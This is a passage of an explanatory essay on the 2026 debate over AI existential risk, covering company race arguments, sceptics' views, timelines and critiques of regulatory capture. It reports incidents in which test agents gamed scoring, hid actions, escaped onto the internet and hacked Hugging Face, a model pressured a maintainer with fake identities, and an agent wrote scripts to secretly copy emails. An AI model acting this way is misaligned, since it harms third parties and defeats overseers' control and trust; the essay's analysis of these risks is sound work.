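The defence also assumes that the company using it is more careful than its rivals. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both believed this of their own companies, but at most one company can be right that all its rivals are less careful, and the others are adding to the danger because they are mistaken. None of them is well placed to judge, since each sees its own precautions in detail and its competitors' mainly when they fail.

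Even if both assumptions hold, the argument is a much better reason not to stop for good than not to wait. Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for about four months and was still worth $1.5 trillion by November. That delayed sales, and delaying research might have hurt the company more. But a company that can give up a large part of its lead to prevent cyberattacks could presumably give up some of it to study whether its next model is aligned. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI committee that oversees safety, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and management they would need to stop later, when it matters most. He was speaking for himself, and OpenAI has not adopted his view.

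A company that sincerely offers this defence should want to escape the race, and could promise to stop at a stated point if named rivals did the same and allowed inspections. If the rivals refused, it would not have to stop. The companies have come close to making such a promise but have not made one. Anthropic has asked developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. OpenAI has committed to working with other developers on shared standards, "with or without government support". Its representatives also say they have discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). If a company declined a rival's offer whose terms everyone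 could verify, the defence would start to look like an excuse.

Outsiders can already test the companies by their lobbying. A law that binds every developer removes the fear of falling behind domestic rivals, so a company that wants to be careful but feels trapped by competition should push for a strict one. Anthropic's draft bill is awkward evidence because it would have overridden parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal government work, replied that any override should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He promised to revise the wording to leave more to the states. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was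 Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that this would be an improvement, but objects that Anthropic was circulating the draft as late as September, when its chief executive was saying publicly that AI was moving too fast.

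## What are the grounds for thinking the risk small or unproven?

The case for strict laws and a coordinated slowdown depends largely on the danger being real, and many well-informed people think it is small or that nobody has shown it to be large. They mainly dispute whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, whether serious failures will come early enough for people to correct them, how fast AI will progress, and whether defences will keep up.

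### Designing AI that stays controllable

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people compete for power because they evolved as social animals. Intelligence alone produces no such drive, they argued, so a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe much as they made jet engines safe, by finding faults and improving the design.

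LeCun has also proposed a design for an AI system, in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of each possible plan. A separate module scores how bad each predicted result would be, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest score. Engineers fix part of the scoring by hand, and training cannot change it. They could use this part to set limits, such as never injuring anyone. LeCun argues that the system would have to respect these limits because it does nothing except minimise its score.

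In a 2019 debate with LeCun, Stuart Russell replied that a machine can resist people without any drive to dominate them. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so even that goal gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun proposes adding more limits, as legislators do when people find loopholes.

But the hand-written limits depend on the learned model. The system can avoid injuring someone only if the model correctly predicts the injury, and a search for the best-scoring plan will tend to find cases where the prediction is wrong. Suppose the system considers a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its check catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones, leaving ten. If cutting corners makes those ten score better than the harmless plans, the system will choose one of them.

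Nobody has yet tested LeCun's design at the scale of today's leading models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to develop it. The most capable models of 2026 are still language models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. LeCun has long said that nobody can make language models fully controllable. He also used to say that they would stall well short of human abilities, but that prediction is now much harder to rely on. His case is therefore a reason for hope about a kind of AI that the leading companies are mostly not building.

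### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They expect AI to transform society, but call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can decide how much power to give a capable system.

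They expect people to keep that choice partly because adoption is slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but developers needed more than two decades to improve self-driving cars, because the cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about, but still expected AI's effects, good and bad, to take decades.

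Narayanan and Kapoor also expect failures to come early. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a company. A system that only pretends to behave well would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve. They would also borrow safeguards from ordinary engineering that don't depend on the system's good intentions, such as giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit.

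The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. It argues that the most eager adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals rarely use modern AI to predict sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. The adopters who matter most for existential risk are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can start using its own new model for research at once.

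Competition may also weaken human control. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes how a firm that waits for slow human decisions can lose business to one that doesn't. Every firm might then give up human checks, even if all would prefer to keep them.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the wider economy, growth was still average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent in spring 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI companies have adopted AI very quickly, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because up to two million people at the Pentagon now use AI each week, although mostly for office work.

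The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary security would work against a very capable AI system. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. A company can protect itself from common criminals with good passwords and spam filters, because it knows the filters aren't working against it. An intelligence agency can't assume the same of its staff, so it also has to check their loyalty. By this reasoning, controls are very useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but only alignment would help against a far more capable system.

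Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI. They made two testable predictions: that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply on LessWrong, argues that some of these predictions have already failed or soon will. Whether the predictions hold matters for safety, because people can supervise AI only if it cannot easily mislead them.

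### Whether defences keep up

Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who need nobody's approval to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and base their argument on what defenders can do. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials.

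These measures would help against a misaligned AI as well as a terrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer them to restrictions on AI models because they think rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions delay rivals by only a few months, a country that has not used the time to strengthen its defences will be no safer afterwards.

They do not think this will happen automatically. They write that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that governments have done little to prepare. This fits poorly with Narayanan's answer, on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, to the question of how ready people are for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

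The main weakness of relying on resilience is that people must be able to recover from the first disaster and learn from it. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that they get only one chance to align a very powerful system. If so, they will be able to do neither. Better hospitals and backup power would save many lives in a cyberattack, but they would not restore control that people had permanently lost.

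Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that governments cannot simply combine policies suited to AI as a normal technology with policies meant to contain a superintelligence. Making powerful AI widely available spreads power and strengthens defences if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. Concentrating AI in a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but would also make those companies more powerful.

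### How fast progress could go

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects AI to automate all work eventually, but probably not soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI recursively improves itself without extra computer chips, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence for this was weak and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

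In November 2026, Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, about 14 years off, though people sometimes describe him as thinking it is decades away. In an earlier podcast, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected AI that transforms economic growth to take at least 30 to 35 years. The two forecasts concern slightly different events, but his timeline has clearly shortened.

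Erdil's view gives more reason to avoid panic than to dismiss concern. If such an explosion had a 50 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control, his estimate would imply a 5 to 10 per cent risk from this route within three years, and Kokotajlo's would imply more than 25 per cent. Erdil has not accepted that assumption. The two also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but both wanted a serious plan.

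Many people who use AI every day doubt that it is close to improving itself. One wrote to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was not what they saw at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is for well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. Neither shows how much AI research is open-ended and how much is well-specified.

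The economics writer Noah Smith suspects that the whole dispute over an intelligence explosion is a distraction. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears is about whether one is near. He has a point, because even without an explosion, people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. Slower progress would give people more time to notice this, but would not stop them from handing over decisions.

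### Killing everyone is hard

Human extinction is much harder to cause than a disaster that leaves survivors, because people live on every continent, at sea and in polar research stations, and they adapt when conditions change. RAND's researchers concluded that it would be immensely hard for AI to cause extinction, though they did not rule it out.

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should trace the path to it. Its two writers have spent years criticising environmentalists' predictions of doom. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but that in their experience new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the sensible precautions are less sweeping than those predicting doom suggest.

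There are two good replies. One is that AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing many people, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors does not affect most of the argument. The other is that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly. An epidemic dies down when it runs out of people to infect, and a war ends when one side gives up, but a system that controlled the world's industry could continue for centuries. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes scenarios in which AI takes control first and people die out later, by accident or because the AI has gained new knowledge or abilities.

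The objection is still a good reason to think extinction less likely than permanent disempowerment, and to distrust any estimate that treats them as the same event. The demand for a path is also fair, although nobody can describe in detail how something much more capable than people would defeat them. A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing a single move. That prediction is sound because grandmasters have played beginners many times, but there is no such record of people facing a superintelligence.

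### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that there are two sound ways to arrive at a probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, and the other is to calculate from an exact model, as poker players do. They argue that neither method works for AI, because nothing like superintelligence has happened before and nobody has a model of it. The remaining estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

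"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because they had not yet measured its orbit precisely, and later observations all but ruled out an impact. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from the unpredictability of the future and more observations could not remove it.

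The AI Futures Project doubts that the two cases are so different. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40 per cent. These numbers are also personal judgements, but few people would ignore the risk for that reason. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic was still too speculative to worry about. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating great uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety.

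Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend money on research, early warnings and better defences. They mainly object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But their asteroid example supports their opponents' case, because astronomers rightly issued a formal warning when the chance of an impact passed 1 per cent, before they knew whether the true risk was zero.

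The objection matters most for expensive measures. Suppose the probability of extinction is somewhere between 0.01 and 10 per cent, and a measure would reduce it by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the measure would save an expected 80,000 to 80 million lives. A research programme costing a few billion dollars would be worth it at either end of the range. A permanent worldwide ban might be worth it only near the top, so someone who wants a ban has to defend at least a rough range for the probability.

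*The Economics of p(doom)* tries to estimate how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid the risk. The amount is large even when the probability is low, and if nobody could remove the risk completely, the planner might choose not to build transformative AI at all. This last conclusion can reverse if extra wealth keeps making people better off without limit. The calculation shows what to do for a given probability but does not estimate that probability, so it does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor.

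The science writer Philip Ball complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that when Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, hardly any journalists asked where the number came from. They should have asked, but a number without a sound basis might as easily be too low as too high, and it is no reason to prefer an estimate of zero.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

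The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the broadest attempt to summarise the evidence. Thirty-three governments backed its first edition, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which based its research priorities on that edition. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

Bengio and his colleagues concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release.

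They reported, without trying to settle the question, that some experts find a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the result could be so severe, even extinction. They traced the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will deploy it. LeCun mostly disagrees with the worried experts about behaviour, Erdil about how soon the capabilities will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor about deployment, so new evidence could persuade one of them without persuading the others.

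The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first report in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That description covers much milder cases than a loss of control with no clear way back, and loss of control in this broader sense had arguably already happened.

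### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, each in a separate, closed environment. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises the findings of a later investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. Some tasks were effectively impossible, so the agents looked for other ways to succeed. They found a way to communicate, divided up the work, and tried to interfere with the scoring and hide some of what they were doing. They also got onto the internet, and many reached Hugging Face, whose systems were compromised from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July.

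The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

People who worry about existential risk see several steps of their argument in these events. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the attack served their goal, and they deceived people along the way. Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, and that the same could easily happen in financial markets. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many safety researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn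 to hide their reasoning.

Sceptics blame bad security and bad management. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling the agents "rogue" distracts from how OpenAI designed the test and what its managers decided. Writers in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their view as a middle ground between those of the safety researchers and the cybersecurity experts.

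The argument for existential risk does not depend on whether the agents had any volition. It requires only a system that pursues some result by means that nobody authorised, and these agents did that. But they pursued a good score on a test that OpenAI had given them. There is no sign that they sought lasting power, and people stopped them. In Stix and colleagues' terms, this was at most a "bounded" loss of control, which does not show that AI could keep control while people were trying to take it back.

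The incidents are harder to reconcile with one part of the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, and that a system would have to prove reliable before anyone gave it access to important decisions. But OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test, using access nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that stronger isolation and monitoring, which they had recommended, would have prevented much of this.

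The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the models had mistaken real targets for part of the test, which would also be reassuring. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October 2026, reports that when the institute replayed its scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet the same model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

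It remains unclear whether developers can correct such failures in time. The agents at OpenAI had already misbehaved in May, when they took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and posed as its administrator. Moody (2026), writing for Techdirt, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September. If the company knew by July, knowing about the early failure did not enable it to prevent a more serious one.

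Evidence from later models is mixed. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better behaviour. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to someone unauthorised, though it never ran them. The company was not sure of the cause but thought it might be training meant to make its models harder for attackers to manipulate.

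## Is the concern self-serving, or a distraction from present harms?

Many critics focus less on the argument for existential risk than on the people who make it. Some accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out rivals. Others say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, or that the concern comes from a small, rich network linked to effective altruism. Each accusation needs its own evidence. A company's lobbying can be evidence of what it wants, for example, but not of whether lawmakers have neglected discrimination. Proving all of these accusations would still not show that AI is safe.

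### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has alleged it most often. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, collects his remarks. In May 2025 he called a superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping it "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". That October he accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

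His economic argument is about fixed costs. In his reply to Amodei's November plan, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that big laboratories can absorb the cost of such rules but makers of small custom models cannot. For example, an audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.04 per cent of revenue at a company that takes in $50 billion and 40 per cent at a start-up that takes in $50 million, so the large company might well welcome it.

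Companies have gained before from safety regulation they supported. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an article in the partisan newsletter Malone News, notes that Chicago's big meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers persuaded lawmakers to keep funding it from the Treasury, and their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. But the meat did need inspecting, since government investigators had confirmed much of the filth that Upton Sinclair described in his novel *The Jungle*.

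How well the charge fits AI depends on who has to obey the rules. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would avoid most of them. Sacks's objection would be strong against a law that covered every small model. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and modify, so exempting small models would leave some of these concerns unaddressed.

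Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, argues that Meta has the most to lose. But by the column's own figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year while OpenAI and Anthropic lost money, so Meta can more easily afford audits. The column makes a stronger point when it notes that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which would cost a company more if its products did more harm. But in November Amodei said that companies should remain liable even if they had followed the rules.

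The companies' lobbying only partly fits the charge. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after lawmakers had softened it. The governor then vetoed it. Companies using fear to obtain strict rules would have had little reason to resist that bill. By September 2026 OpenAI's position had changed. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills, according to Malone News. The clearest case of a company acting in its own interest is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. But that bill suggests Anthropic wants lighter rules, whereas Sacks accuses the companies of wanting heavy ones.

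Elon Musk's behaviour supports the charge better. He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking other developers to pause.

Warnings of extinction might also serve as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of AI, called the 2023 statement on extinction "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. But the warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. Shares slipped on the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington now regards the heads of AI companies as a political liability.

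Advertising also can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Turing and Wiener had no AI products, and Jacob Coxon and Bilal Chughtai had left their employers before they spoke out. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped collect signatures for the one-sentence statement of 2023, pointed out in TIME that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. Townhall replies that Coxon once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor, and that groups funded by another Anthropic investor were the first to spread his posts. Even if that is true, his resignation ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading was unlikely to help its investors.

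### The "hoax" and the lawsuit

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's call, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Trump was rejecting the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years.

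Trump gave no technical reason for thinking so, but he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks would answer that they never do, so these rules must favour them. The two men cannot both be right, because Trump assumes the rules would ruin the leading companies and Sacks assumes the rules would protect them.

The president was less dismissive than the word "hoax" suggests. He told a conference by telephone the same day that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*. His tone softened by the end of the month, when the White House presented its voluntary accord with six developers. Sceptics can have interests too. ABC News reports that Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed on a podcast that there was too much alarmism, and a slowdown would reduce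 Nvidia's chip sales.

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of everyone who pays for their services. The plaintiffs claim that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' same-day replies formed an illegal agreement among competitors (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement began with the employees' letter of July, and they argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

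The plaintiffs do not deny the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies govern its safety. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Sacks takes a similar position. He told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

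A joint slowdown could be self-serving, since each company would save billions on training without losing ground to the others. But an honest company also has a reason to involve the government, because rivals that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which they would not risk by obeying a statute. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought the companies could start without one.

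### Harm that is already happening

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR after leaving Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the 2023 pause letter, traced the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

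In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and DAIR's Alex Hanna list harms that include wrongful arrests, pornographic deepfakes, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their staff. Companies also pay contractors badly to label disturbing material so that chatbots will not produce it. Bender and Hanna argue that corporate labs use weak research and frightening language to draw regulators' attention to imaginary cases. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Gebru and Bender's, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

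These harms are real, and believing in existential risk is no excuse for neglecting them. The critique is weaker on what AI can do. Bender and Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and denied that they could reason. That comparison now looks wrong. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models have found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency group. Such a system may still lack understanding in Bender's sense, but the danger depends on what it can do.

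Lazar and colleagues made a different argument in 2023, based on timing. They wrote that if the signatories of the extinction statement believed the danger was close, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres immediately. Since nobody did, they inferred that most signatories presumably thought runaway AI was some way off, so more urgent harms deserved more weight. That inference was reasonable then, but it no longer applies to people such as Paul Christiano, who now expect serious danger within months or a few years. The point about data centres, however, has become more awkward for executives who say that the danger is close and keep building.

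The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely, but this does not settle how much time or money to take from other problems.

### Testing the distraction claim

The best evidence on whether extinction talk distracts the public is a PNAS paper by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

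Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In the last experiment they rated whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

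The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would normally look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the May result just missed significance. In June, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

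This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which frightened readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It cannot show what happens to lawmakers' time or research money. Participants could give every danger the top score, but parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise says that the experiments do not settle questions about institutions' agendas and funding.

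Lawmakers do not seem to have forgotten present harms. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, while no federal law yet requires developers to prevent a loss of control. The EU's AI Act addresses loss of control and also restricts live facial recognition by the police. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords inquiry called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. But we cannot know what laws politicians would have written if extinction had never come up. The same article also argues that a debate over whether to focus on rich countries' present harms or their worst fears leaves out the global South, where misinformation campaigns had already done damage in Kenya before large language models arrived.

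*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. Safety research had therefore not pushed ethics out of these conferences, although two of the 12 specialise in ethics and only one, which is much smaller, specialises in safety. The three groups made up about 6 per cent of the papers, so both fields lose far more researchers to the rest of AI than to each other. A count of papers does not measure how much money each field received.

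### Who pays, and who knows whom

A few large donors fund work on existential risk. Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn have both funded AI safety groups for years, and both invested in Anthropic. Townhall says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute and was its largest listed donor. The institute organised the open letter, signed by Musk, that called for a pause on AI development. Sacks has also said that METR is not independent of Anthropic, because it has ties to the company's investors and staff.

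These ties are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but the people in the network do not act together on Anthropic's behalf. The Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Moskovitz's foundation, organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Tallinn signed the pause letter. METR said that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. The opposing interests are also much richer. A billion dollars over many years is small compared with the $500 billion in computing deals that Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic alone.

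Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two relevant papers, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random. One per cent of the authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general pattern of co-authorship. Ethics researchers also mostly worked with one another, so if these findings are grounds for calling safety research a clique, the same applies to ethics research.

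Some critics object to the network's philosophy more than its money. Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the drive's supporters use words such as "safety" to evade accountability. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) calls longtermism the main ideological instrument big AI companies use to launder their reputations.

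This history may help explain why some founders wanted to build AGI, and it is a reason to worry about whose interests they might overlook. But it does not affect whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off. The concern does not depend on longtermism either. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, caring about people alive now is reason enough to prevent it.

Shared origins matter more for how much weight the evidence deserves. Donors decide which questions researchers can afford to study, and a donor worried about AI will probably fund more searches for deception by AI models than studies of why those searches might exaggerate it. People with other funding can remedy this by repeating the work. The UK AI Security Institute does some of this with public money, though it recruits from the same community.

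### Working on both problems

Some organisations reject the choice between present and future harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects making AGI the sole focus. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future, quoted by Truthout, distrusts everything the industry's billionaires say but still wants people to take them seriously when they call their technology dangerous. She wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm.

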